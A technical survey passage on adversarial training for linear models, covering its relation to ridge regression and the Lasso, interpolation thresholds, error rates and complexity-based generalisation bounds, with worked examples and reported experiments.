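A larger dual norm raises every term of this sum, so adversarial training favours small weights. Ridge regression also favours small weights, by adding the penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error. The Lasso instead adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which sets some weights exactly to zero.

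Two examples are enough to compare the Lasso with adversarial training. Let $x_1=(1,0)$ with target 2 and $x_2=(0,1)$ with target 1, so that $w=(2,1)$ fits both exactly. The Lasso reduces each weight by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. Its solution is $(2-\lambda,\,1-\lambda)$ up to $\lambda=1$, then $(2-\lambda,\,0)$ up to $\lambda=2$, and zero after that. Adversarial training under an $\ell_\infty$ attack gives the following weights.

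| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Adversarially trained weights | Lasso penalty $\lambda$ with the same solution |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | any point on the line from (2, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 to 1 |
| 0.55 | (0.69, 0) | 1.31 |
| 0.6 | (0.38, 0) | 1.62 |
| 2/3 or more | (0, 0) | 2 or more |

For $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 2/3, the second weight is zero and the first is $(2-3\varepsilon)/((1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2)$. Both methods pass through the same weight vectors on the way to zero. But the Lasso starts to shrink the weights as soon as $\lambda$ is positive, whereas adversarial training keeps them at $(2,1)$ until $\varepsilon=0.5$ and then jumps to $(1,0)$.

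### The interpolation threshold

Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the solution stays put at small radii whenever the model can fit the training data exactly. Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are the inputs, and $y$ the vector of targets. If $X$ has rank $n$, as it usually does when there are more weights than examples, then many weight vectors interpolate the data, meaning that $Xw=y$. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm: the smallest $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ attacks and the smallest $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With $\varepsilon=0$, training has no reason to prefer one interpolator to another. For positive $\varepsilon$, the minimum-norm interpolator solves the minimax problem if and only if $\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon$, where

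$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha\ \text{ maximises }\ \alpha\cdot y\ \text{ subject to }\ \|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1,$$

and the norm in the constraint is the attack's own.

By convex duality, the largest value of $\alpha\cdot y$ equals the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, so $|\hat\alpha_i|$ measures how fast that norm changes with target $i$. If the model misses target $i$ by a small amount $r$, its norm can fall by about $|\hat\alpha_i|r$. The term inside the square for example $i$ then grows by $r$, while the terms for all $n$ examples shrink by $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|r$. These terms all start at $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the sum of squares falls only if $n\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|>1$. The threshold $\bar\varepsilon$ is the radius at which this becomes true for the example with the largest $|\hat\alpha_i|$. In the two-example dataset, both entries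 of $\hat\alpha$ have absolute value 1 and $n=2$, which gives $\bar\varepsilon=0.5$.

Ridge regression and the Lasso reach a minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The squared residual is flat near zero, so a small residual adds almost nothing to the loss, and any positive penalty is enough to move the solution away from interpolation. The worst-case loss contains the absolute residual multiplied by the norm. This term has a kink at zero residual, so it grows in proportion to even a small residual.

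The solution is exactly $w=0$ if and only if the radius satisfies $\varepsilon\ge\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but does not normally make them exactly zero, so $\ell_2$ adversarial training differs from it at both small and large radii. On the two-example dataset, $\ell_2$ training gives $w=(2,1)$ for radii up to 0.56 and $w=0$ for radii of 0.75 or more.

Training at any positive radius up to $\bar\varepsilon$ therefore gives the same weights and the same robustness. For $\ell_2$ attacks, ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, started at zero, also gives these weights, because it too converges to the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm.

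How much robustness this provides depends on the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the square root of the robust generalisation error by the square root of the standard error plus a term that, for an interpolator, equals the test radius times $\|w\|_*$. The bound limits the error an attack can add, but a model with a small norm can still predict badly without any attack. When the norms do not match, as when an $\ell_\infty$ adversary attacks the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$, and adding input variables can then make the model more vulnerable.

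### When the solution is ridge regression or the Lasso

Between the two extremes, what separates adversarial training from ridge regression and the Lasso is the middle term of the expanded squared loss, which multiplies the norm by the average absolute residual. Ribeiro and colleagues found a condition that removes this dependence on the residuals $r_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$. Let $s_i$ be the sign of the residual $r_i$ at the solution, with no residual exactly zero, and suppose that $\sum_i s_ix_i=0$. Then $\sum_i|r_i|=\sum_i s_iy_i-w\cdot\sum_i s_ix_i=\sum_i s_iy_i$, which does not change with $w$ as long as the signs stay the same. The solution therefore also minimises

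$$\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\Big(\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_i s_iy_i\Big)^2.$$

This penalty depends on $w$ only through $\|w\|_*$ and increases with it. A solution trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks is therefore also a Lasso solution for some $\lambda$, and one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks is also a ridge solution for some $\lambda$, although no formula converts $\varepsilon$ into $\lambda$.

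A simpler set of conditions, which does not require computing the signs, is that all targets are positive, every column of $X$ averages to zero, and the solution satisfies $\|w\|_*\le\min_i|y_i|/\|x_i\|$. No prediction can then exceed its target, so no residual is negative. These conditions describe the heavily regularised end of the path, where the model underpredicts every target.

For the rest of the path, Ribeiro and colleagues give an approximate argument. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average of $s_ix_i$ should be close to zero in a large sample. This would follow if the signs were independent of the inputs, but shrinking the weights leaves residuals that are correlated with the inputs. The argument therefore makes the resemblance to the Lasso plausible without proving an equivalence. In their experiment on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients,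 with ten inputs such as body mass index and blood pressure, the weights from $\ell_\infty$ training and from the Lasso are almost indistinguishable along the whole path, including where the conditions fail.

### Perturbing columns instead of rows

Regression does have an exact equivalence between robustness and a norm penalty, but with a different adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary add a matrix $\Delta$ to $X$ and limit the Euclidean length of each column $\Delta_j$ to $c_j$. A column contains the values of one feature across the whole dataset. They proved that

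$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2\ =\ \|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_{j=1}^d c_j|w_j|.$$

The triangle inequality shows that the left side is at most the right, because perturbing column $j$ changes the residual vector by $-w_j\Delta_j$, whose length is at most $c_j|w_j|$. The adversary attains this bound by giving every change its maximum length and pointing it in the direction of the original residual vector, so the two sides are equal.

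When the $c_j$ are all equal, the right-hand side is the objective of the square-root Lasso, which replaces the Lasso's squared error with its square root. It has the same solutions as the Lasso, but at different values of the penalty parameter. Other limits on $\Delta$ give other penalties. For example, limiting the Euclidean length of the whole matrix gives a multiple of $\|w\|_2$.

In adversarial training the adversary perturbs rows, and each example has its own budget $\varepsilon$. The adversary can't move budget between examples, so it increases every absolute residual by the same amount. The column adversary instead has a budget for each feature, which it divides among the examples in proportion to their residuals, so most of the perturbation goes to the examples that the model fits worst.

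If an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change each entry of $X$ by up to $\varepsilon$, it can change a column of $n$ entries by a vector of length at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. A column adversary with $c_j=\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ can therefore do everything this row adversary can, and usually more. With two data points whose residuals are 3 and 0, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=1$, the row adversary can raise the absolute residuals to 4 and 1, which gives a residual vector of length 4.12. The column adversary can raise the length to $3+\sqrt2\approx4.41$. The two worst cases are equal when all residuals have the same absolute value. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_1>0$, the row adversary's worst case splits into a fitting term plus a norm only in that case.

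The two adversaries also suit different problems. Xu and colleagues had in mind features produced by a noisy pre-processing step, which corrupts a column of the training data. Adversarial examples are single inputs altered, usually after training, so the column theorem alone does not bound the error on a perturbed new input.

One explanation of why the Lasso ignores some features is that a feature gets a non-zero weight only if it remains useful under every allowed perturbation of its column. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same explanation. But robustness in this sense does not make the fitted weights stable. Xu and colleagues proved that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be algorithmically stable, which would require that a small change to the training set change the result only a little.

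### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

The square-root Lasso has a practical advantage that adversarial training shares. Suppose $y_i=w_0\cdot x_i+\xi_i$, with true weights $w_0$ and noise $\xi_i$. To guarantee a small error, the Lasso needs a $\lambda$ proportional to the size of the noise, which the user rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if

$$\varepsilon>3\,\frac{\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty}{\|\xi\|_1},$$

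then the solution $\hat w$ of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training satisfies

$$\frac1n\|X(\hat w-w_0)\|_2^2\ \le\ 8\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big(\frac{\|\xi\|_1}{n}+10\,\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big).$$

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition, so the required radius stays the same. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and inputs with bounded entries, $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is enough. For large $n$, the error is then of order $\sigma\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, as for a Lasso tuned with knowledge of $\sigma$. The second term in the bracket comes from choosing $\varepsilon$ without knowing the noise level, and it remains even when the noise is almost zero.

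The left side of the bound is a standard (non-adversarial) in-sample error, which compares the predictions of $\hat w$ and $w_0$ on the training inputs. In large samples, the radius in the theorem is above the interpolation threshold. An interpolator reproduces the noise in the targets, so its in-sample error is about $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ is, and the bound would be false for it.

### Experiments on synthetic data and wheat genomes

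Ribeiro and colleagues tested the theory in five settings. Three used synthetic data: independent Gaussian inputs, noisy measurements of a hidden low-dimensional variable, and random projections of Gaussian inputs. The fourth applied random cosine features, which behave like an untrained layer of a neural network, to the diabetes data. The fifth used the genomes of 504 wheat lines to predict a continuous trait.

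The training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted $\bar\varepsilon$ in all five cases. With 60 examples and 200 Gaussian inputs, for instance, the training error of ridge regression and the Lasso approached zero only gradually as their penalties shrank. The threshold also grew with the number of features, relative to the typical size of an input. For the cosine features, the threshold itself fell, but the inputs shrank faster. Training at the attack's radius did not always give the lowest error under that attack.

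On the wheat data with 1,000 genetic features, the Lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, each with its best penalty or radius, predicted unperturbed test data much better than the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator. With more features, the three methods performed similarly. The researchers also set the radius from the theorem, substituting randomly drawn Gaussian noise for the unknown $\xi$. The theorem's factor of 3 was too conservative, so they replaced it with 0.5 after some trial. The resulting fixed rule did about as well as a Lasso with its penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation. This supports the claim about unknown noise, although the 0.5 was itself tuned.

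### Faster rates for sparse weights

If only $s$ of the $d$ true weights are non-zero, the error can fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved this for $\ell_\infty$ training under the restricted eigenvalue condition. When $d>n$, some directions $v$ satisfy $Xv=0$, and the data cannot distinguish $w_0$ from $w_0+v$. The condition requires that no such direction be close to sparse. Write $v_S$ for the entries of $v$ in a set $S$ of features and $v_{S^c}$ for the others. There must be a constant $\gamma>0$ such that

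$$\frac{\|Xv\|_2}{\sqrt n\,\|v\|_2}\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for every } v\neq0 \text{ with } \|v_{S^c}\|_1\le 3\|v_S\|_1 \text{ for some } S \text{ of at most } s \text{ features.}$$

They assume Gaussian noise, and columns of $X$ scaled to length at most $\sqrt n$. With $\varepsilon$ a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, and with $\sigma$ and $\|w_0\|_2$ bounded, they show that with high probability

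$$\frac1n\|X(\hat w-w_0)\|_2^2\ \lesssim\ \frac{s\log d}{n}.$$

This is the minimax rate over all $s$-sparse weight vectors, up to a logarithmic factor, and the Lasso and the square-root Lasso already attained it. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial training does not worsen the rate of sparse estimation, but it does not show an improvement over these older methods.

The rate again concerns standard, in-sample prediction error, and $\varepsilon$ is a tuning parameter that shrinks as data accumulate. Someone who needs protection at a fixed radius can't set $\varepsilon$ this way. The multiplier on $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is also large, between 5 and 6, so with $d=1{,}000$ and $n=500$ the radius is about 0.65, when a typical input entry has size 1.

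Xie and Huo extend the analysis to features that come in groups, such as genes in the same pathway. The adversary may perturb each group $l$ by a vector $\delta_l$ with $\omega_l\|\delta_l\|_2\le\varepsilon$, where $\omega_l$ is a chosen weight. The dual norm is then $\sum_l\|w_l\|_2/\omega_l$, and penalising it tends to set whole groups of weights to zero. The matching group condition again bounds $\|Xv\|_2$ from below, but only for directions $v$ concentrated on at most $g$ groups, and in terms of the length of $v$ on those groups alone. Under this condition, the error bound has a rate similar to that of the group Lasso, which uses the same kind of penalty. The bound improves on the ungrouped one when the non-zero weights fill a few groups, but it too applies to standard prediction error.

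### The weights with the lowest robust error

To study robust error at a fixed radius, one needs to know which weights minimise it. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, calculated them for $\ell_2$ attacks and Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $Q(w)=(w-w_0)^\top\Sigma(w-w_0)+\sigma^2$ be the standard error. The residual is Gaussian, so its mean absolute value is $c_0\sqrt{Q(w)}$ with $c_0=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, and

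$$R_\varepsilon(w)=Q(w)+2\varepsilon c_0\|w\|_2\sqrt{Q(w)}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The robust error increases with both the standard error and $\|w\|_2$. Its minimiser $w^*$ must therefore have the lowest standard error among all weights of the same norm, which makes it a ridge solution, $w^*=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma w_0$, for some $\lambda$ that depends on $\varepsilon$. With unlimited Gaussian data, adversarial training is therefore exactly equivalent to ridge regression. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the same reasoning with $\|w\|_1$ in place of $\|w\|_2$ gives the Lasso.

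Xing and colleagues mainly measure error against the noiseless target $w_0\cdot x$, which amounts to setting $\sigma=0$ in the formula. If the inputs are also independent with variance 1, so that $\Sigma=I$, the best weights are a multiple of $w_0$:

$$w^*=\begin{cases}w_0 & \varepsilon\le c_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon c_0}{1-2\varepsilon c_0+\varepsilon^2}\,w_0 & c_0<\varepsilon<1/c_0\\[6pt] 0 & \varepsilon\ge 1/c_0\approx1.25.\end{cases}$$

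Up to a radius of 0.80, robustness does not increase the standard error, which stays at zero. At $\varepsilon=1$ the best weights are half of $w_0$, and the standard error is a quarter of what predicting zero would give. Both the initial flat stretch in the standard error and the interpolation threshold occur because $\sqrt{Q}$ has a kink at $Q=0$. If noise in the targets counts as error, $Q$ is never zero, so the kink disappears and the best weights shrink at any positive radius.

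The robust-optimal weights depend on $\Sigma$ as well as on $w_0$, and this makes them harder to estimate. Suppose $\|w_0\|_2\le B$ and $d$ is small compared with $n$. Xing and colleagues show that for some radius, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared distance from $w^*$ of at least order $d(\sigma^2+B^2)/n$. In ordinary regression without noise, $d$ independent examples determine $w_0$ exactly. Here the bound stays positive at $\sigma=0$, because the sample still leaves $\Sigma$ uncertain. If $w_0$ has only $s$ non-zero entries and the correlation between inputs fades with the distance between their indices, at a speed given by an exponent $a$, the lower bound drops to order

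$$\frac{s\sigma^2(1+\log(d/s))}{n}+B^2n^{-2a/(2a+1)}.$$

These bounds concern the distance between weight vectors, not robust error directly.

Xing and colleagues propose a two-stage estimator that uses no perturbed training examples. The first stage estimates $w_0$ and $\Sigma$, using least squares and the sample covariance in general, or the Lasso and a sparse covariance estimate when the problem is sparse. The second stage substitutes these estimates into the formula for $R_\varepsilon$ and minimises it. The resulting estimator attains the lower bound for dense weights, and for sparse weights when $d$ is sufficiently larger than $s$. Because unlabelled inputs carry information about $\Sigma$, adding $n_1$ of them improves the dense rate to $d\sigma^2/n+dB^2/(n+n_1)$. The method's weakness is that $c_0$ comes from the Gaussian assumption, which image data, for example, do not satisfy.

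In simulations with 300 inputs, 200 examples and ten non-zero weights, the choice of first stage made a large difference at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The two-stage estimator had a robust error of 0.82 with the Lasso and 2.35 with least squares, compared with a minimum possible error of 0.25. The least-squares version was worse than always predicting zero, which gave 1.89. At $\varepsilon=2$ the two versions were nearly equal, at 1.47 and 1.50, against a minimum of 1.31.

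### Interpolation and robust error in high dimension

Adversarial training can fail in the same way as the least-squares version of that estimator. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, studied $\ell_2$ training at a fixed radius when $d$ grows faster than $n$. Gradient training from zero weights drives the ratio of the worst-case training loss to the mean square of the targets towards zero. On new data, the robust error approaches the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the robust generalisation gap becomes as large as that model's error.

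When the input dimension $d$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$, a very short weight vector $w$ can fit them all. Its squared length, relative to the mean square of the targets, is of order $n/d$. An attack of fixed size $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which becomes negligible, so the training loss under attack is tiny. But $w$ is also almost perpendicular to $w_0$, and its predictions on new inputs are close to zero.

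The interpolation threshold $\bar\varepsilon$ leads to the same conclusion. For independent standard Gaussian inputs and $d$ much larger than $n$, $\bar\varepsilon$ is approximately $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the ratio of the root-mean-square target to the largest target. If $d/n$ grows faster than $\log n$, this threshold eventually exceeds any fixed radius, and adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator. Xing, Song and Cheng ran a simulation with $n=20$ and $d=1{,}000$, where the threshold is around 3, and trained at radii of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The three training curves overlapped and fell to about zero, while the test loss under attack levelled off well above zero.

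Adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the adversarial training loss makes the robust error converge to its minimum $R_\varepsilon(w^*)$ when $w_0$ is sparse, $\Sigma=I$ and the attack is slightly smoothed. The penalty must shrink to zero, but no faster than about $\sqrt{(s\log d)/n}$, and the radius must be small enough that the best weights are not zero. Unlike the rates of Ribeiro and colleagues and of Xie and Huo, this result is about robust error at a fixed radius. It also requires $w^*$ to be sparse. This follows from the sparsity of $w_0$ when the relevant inputs are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones, but otherwise $w^*$ may not be sparse.

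The failure can also occur under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, even though this attack already puts an $\ell_1$ norm inside the loss. Xing, Song and Cheng find it for radii of order $1/\sqrt d$. This is consistent with Xie and Huo's result, because their radius of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is far larger when $d\gg n$ and is large enough to prevent interpolation. At the smaller radius, the norm inside the loss affects which interpolator is selected but does not stop the model from fitting the noise, so a penalty outside the loss is still useful.

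The extra penalty also helped a large residual network on CIFAR-10, where the theory does not apply. With an $\ell_1$ coefficient of $10^{-5}$, accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255 rose from 50.3% to 54.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.9% to 84.8%.

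## Bounds from the complexity of the model class

The error rates for adversarially trained regression depend on assumptions about the data, such as Gaussian inputs or sparse true weights. Learning theory also has bounds that assume only that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. These bounds limit the robust generalisation gap (robust error on new data minus worst-case loss on the training sample) using a measure of the variety of models that training can choose from.

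### Uniform convergence and random signs

If a classifier is fixed before seeing the data, its training error is an average of $n$ independent losses. When each loss lies between 0 and 1, this average has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so with 10,000 examples it is usually within 0.01 of the expected loss. This reasoning fails for a trained classifier, because it was chosen for its low loss on the same examples. Similarly, if 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, someone will almost certainly get nine or more heads, but that person's coin is still fair.

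Uniform convergence deals with this selection effect by bounding the gap for every classifier in the class at once, so that the bound holds whichever one training picks. The bound needs a measure of how large the class is. Give each training example $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half each. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ of functions is

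$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with only one function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class of $\pm1$-valued functions that can reproduce every sign pattern has complexity 1. The signs split the sample at random into two parts, and the sum compares a function's total on one part with its total on the other. If some function in the class can have very different totals on the two parts, its average on the training sample can also differ from its average on new data.

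Yin and colleagues observe that the standard theorem carries over to robust training directly, since the worst-case loss is itself a loss with the same range. Let $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ contain the worst-case loss of each classifier as a function of $(x,y)$. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the sample, every $w$ in the class satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(w)\ \le\ \hat R_\varepsilon(w)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal L_\varepsilon)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

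Robust margins are easier to work with than losses. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the margin, then $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal L_\varepsilon)$ is at most $L$ times the complexity of the robust margins. A common choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at margin $\gamma$, so $L=1/\gamma$. This loss is never below the error indicator, so a bound on it also bounds the robust error rate.

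### The term that the attack adds

Suppose that $\|w\|_2\le W$ for all weights in the class and $\|x\|_2\le\rho$ for all inputs. The robust margin of example $i$ is $y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the complexity of the robust margins is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_w\Big(w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i\ -\ \varepsilon\|w\|_*\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)\Big].$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can bound the two parts separately. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the first part by $W$ times the length of $\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$. The mean squared length of this vector is $\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2\le n\rho^2$, because the cross terms average to zero. Dividing by $n$ shows that the first part contributes at most $W\rho/\sqrt n$, the usual bound without an attack.

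The second part depends on $w$ only through its dual norm. When $\sum_i\sigma_i$ is positive, the best choice is $w=0$. When it is negative, the best choice is a $w$ with the largest dual norm in the class, which we can call $M$. The sum of the signs is at most $\sqrt n$ in absolute value on average, and it is negative about half the time. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\text{robust margins})\ \le\ \frac{W\rho}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M}{2\sqrt n}.$$

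Khim and Loh (2018) proved this bound in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* at about the same time as Yin and colleagues, whose version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks lacks the factor of one half. For an $\ell_2$ attack, $M=W$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $M$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of a vector with $\ell_2$ norm $W$. This equals $W\sqrt d$ and is attained when all the weights have equal magnitude.

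With $n=d=10{,}000$, $W=\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the ordinary term is 0.01. In Yin and colleagues' version, an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds another 0.01, which doubles the complexity bound. With the factor of one half, it adds 0.005. An $\ell_2$ attack of the same radius adds 0.00005. For the ramp loss with $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem multiplies the complexity by 20, and its last term is 0.04 at 95% confidence. The bound on the gap is therefore 24 percentage points without an attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it is 44 points in Yin and colleagues' version and 34 with the factor of one half.

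Khim and Loh's method is to replace each classifier $f$ by a transformed function whose ordinary loss equals the robust loss of $f$, and then to apply ordinary theory to the transformed functions. For linear classifiers the transformation is the closed form above. For neural networks they can only bound the robust loss from above, by letting the adversary choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network. The method also gives a bound that starts from the loss on unperturbed training data. For the hinge loss, under the theorem's requirement that losses stay below 1, this is

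$$R_\varepsilon(w)\le\frac1n\sum_i\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i)\big)+\frac kn\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac{2W\rho+\varepsilon M}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of training examples with a robust margin below 1. If there are none, the attack costs only the term $\varepsilon M/\sqrt n$, and Khim and Loh conclude that adversarial perturbations have a fairly limited effect on generalisation. Replacing $k$ by $n$ essentially gives the penalty that comes from letting an adversary shift the whole data distribution within a Wasserstein ball. They note that it is needlessly large when a good robust classifier exists.

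### When the dimension enters

Yin and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from nearly the same bound, because they wrote out the $\sqrt d$ that Khim and Loh leave inside $M$. Whether the $\sqrt d$ appears depends on the norm that limits the attack and the norm that limits the weights. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) worked out every combination in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. If the attack has $\ell_r$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ and the weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most $W$, then $M=W\max(1,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p})$. The factor that multiplies $W$ is as follows.

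| | $\ell_1$ limit on weights | $\ell_2$ limit on weights | $\ell_\infty$ limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 1 | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

The factor is 1 whenever $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore suggest regularising with the dual of the attack norm, which is $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, or with an $\ell_p$ norm of smaller $p$. With $\ell_1$ regularisation, the ordinary term is at most $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ times the largest input entry, so it depends on the dimension only through a logarithm.

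However, a fixed limit $W$ on the $\ell_1$ norm can exclude good robust classifiers. A vector of 10,000 equal entries with $\ell_2$ norm 1 has $\ell_1$ norm 100, so $W = 1$ excludes it. If the good robust classifiers have weights spread over all the inputs, $W$ must grow like $\sqrt d$ to include them, and the bound then depends on the dimension again.

Yin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Reversing all the signs $\sigma_i$ does not change their distribution, and the class contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$. The complexity therefore stays the same if the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_*\sum_i\sigma_i$ is added instead of subtracted. Averaging the two expressions cancels the penalty and shows that the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity. A similar average cancels the data term and shows that the complexity under attack is also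 at least a constant times $\varepsilon M/\sqrt n$. Awasthi and colleagues extended this to all the norms in the table, with the constant $1/(2\sqrt2)$. The upper bound, with the ordinary complexity itself as its first term, is then at most about 2.4 times the lower bound.

In the numerical example, the lower bound is the larger of the ordinary complexity and 0.0035. The ordinary complexity can be as high as 0.01, so the lower bound does not prove that the attack raises the complexity. It proves an increase only when $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is several times the typical length of an input.

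### Why a large bound does not mean a large gap

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is on the complexity, not on the gap of a trained classifier. Up to constants, the complexity determines the largest gap in the class, so some classifier may have a large gap, but training may never choose it. Tu and colleagues note that bounds of this kind do not depend on the algorithm and cover the worst case over all functions in the class.

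In the numerical example, the added term comes from the worst case, a linear classifier whose weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 100. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can move its score by 1. Since the inputs and weights have length at most 1, no score exceeds 1, and the classifier has no positive robust margin on any input. Its robust error is therefore 100% on both the training sample and new data, so the gap between the two is zero.

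The same holds in general. A classifier with a positive robust margin on even one input must satisfy $\varepsilon\|w\|_*<W\rho$. Any other classifier misclassifies every input under attack, so it has no gap between training and population ramp loss, and we can leave it out of the class. For the rest, the added term is at most $W\rho/(2\sqrt n)$, half of the ordinary term, for any dimension and attack norm. The lower bound of order $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ is correct, but when it is much larger than the ordinary term, it is large because the full class includes classifiers that fail on every input under attack.

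The added term also looks less important for realistic inputs. If the pixels of an image have a typical value of 0.5, the input has length $0.5\sqrt d$, so both terms grow with $\sqrt d$ and their ratio is $\varepsilon$. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the attack therefore raises the linear bound by about 3%, which can hardly explain the 49-point gap that experimenters saw in networks on CIFAR-10. For networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on complexity that contains $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ explicitly, whereas known upper bounds without an attack grow only logarithmically with the dimension. But this lower bound, too, applies to the worst network in the class.

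The bound also depends on the data distribution only through the length of the inputs. It gives the same guarantee for two tight, distant clusters as for inputs with random labels, provided the inputs are equally long. A few examples are enough to learn a robust classifier for the clusters, but with random labels a low training error does not imply a low error on new inputs.

### Experiments on MNIST

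Yin and colleagues tested two predictions with linear classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. They trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen images to make the gap visible, and repeated each setting ten times. Adding $\lambda$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights to the adversarial training loss reduced the gap, and larger $\lambda$ reduced it more. A four-layer convolutional network trained on all of MNIST showed the same trend under PGD attacks. These results agree with the theory, but a strong enough penalty always shrinks the gap, so the trend alone does not show that the robust error fell.

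The second prediction was that the gap grows with the dimension. To test it, the images were shrunk from 784 pixels to 196 by merging blocks of four, and enlarged to 3,136 by replacing each pixel with four pixels of half its value. Both operations preserve the $\ell_2$ norm of every image. At the same $\ell_\infty$ radius, the gap was larger for the larger images.

Four half-strength copies of a pixel, each of which the adversary can move by $\varepsilon$, give a linear classifier the same information as the original pixel under an attack of radius $2\varepsilon$. Optimal training on the enlarged images is therefore equivalent to training on the originals at twice the radius, so the experiment does not separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack. The bound is consistent with this equivalence because it depends on $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which also doubles.

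### Counting label patterns

Another measure of complexity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, depends on the labellings a class can produce rather than on lengths. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Halfspace classifiers, which are linear classifiers with an intercept $b$, have VC dimension $d+1$.

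Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended this idea to attacks. They give each classifier a third output, "always wrong", for any input that the adversary can move to either side of the boundary. The ordinary error of this modified classifier equals the robust error of the original. The adversarial VC dimension $v$ is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the modified classifiers produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. To bring the excess robust error over the best classifier in the class below $\tau$ with probability $1-\eta$, minimising the robust training error needs at most

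$$C\,\frac{v\log(v/\tau)+\log(1/\eta)}{\tau^2}$$

examples, where $C$ is a universal constant.

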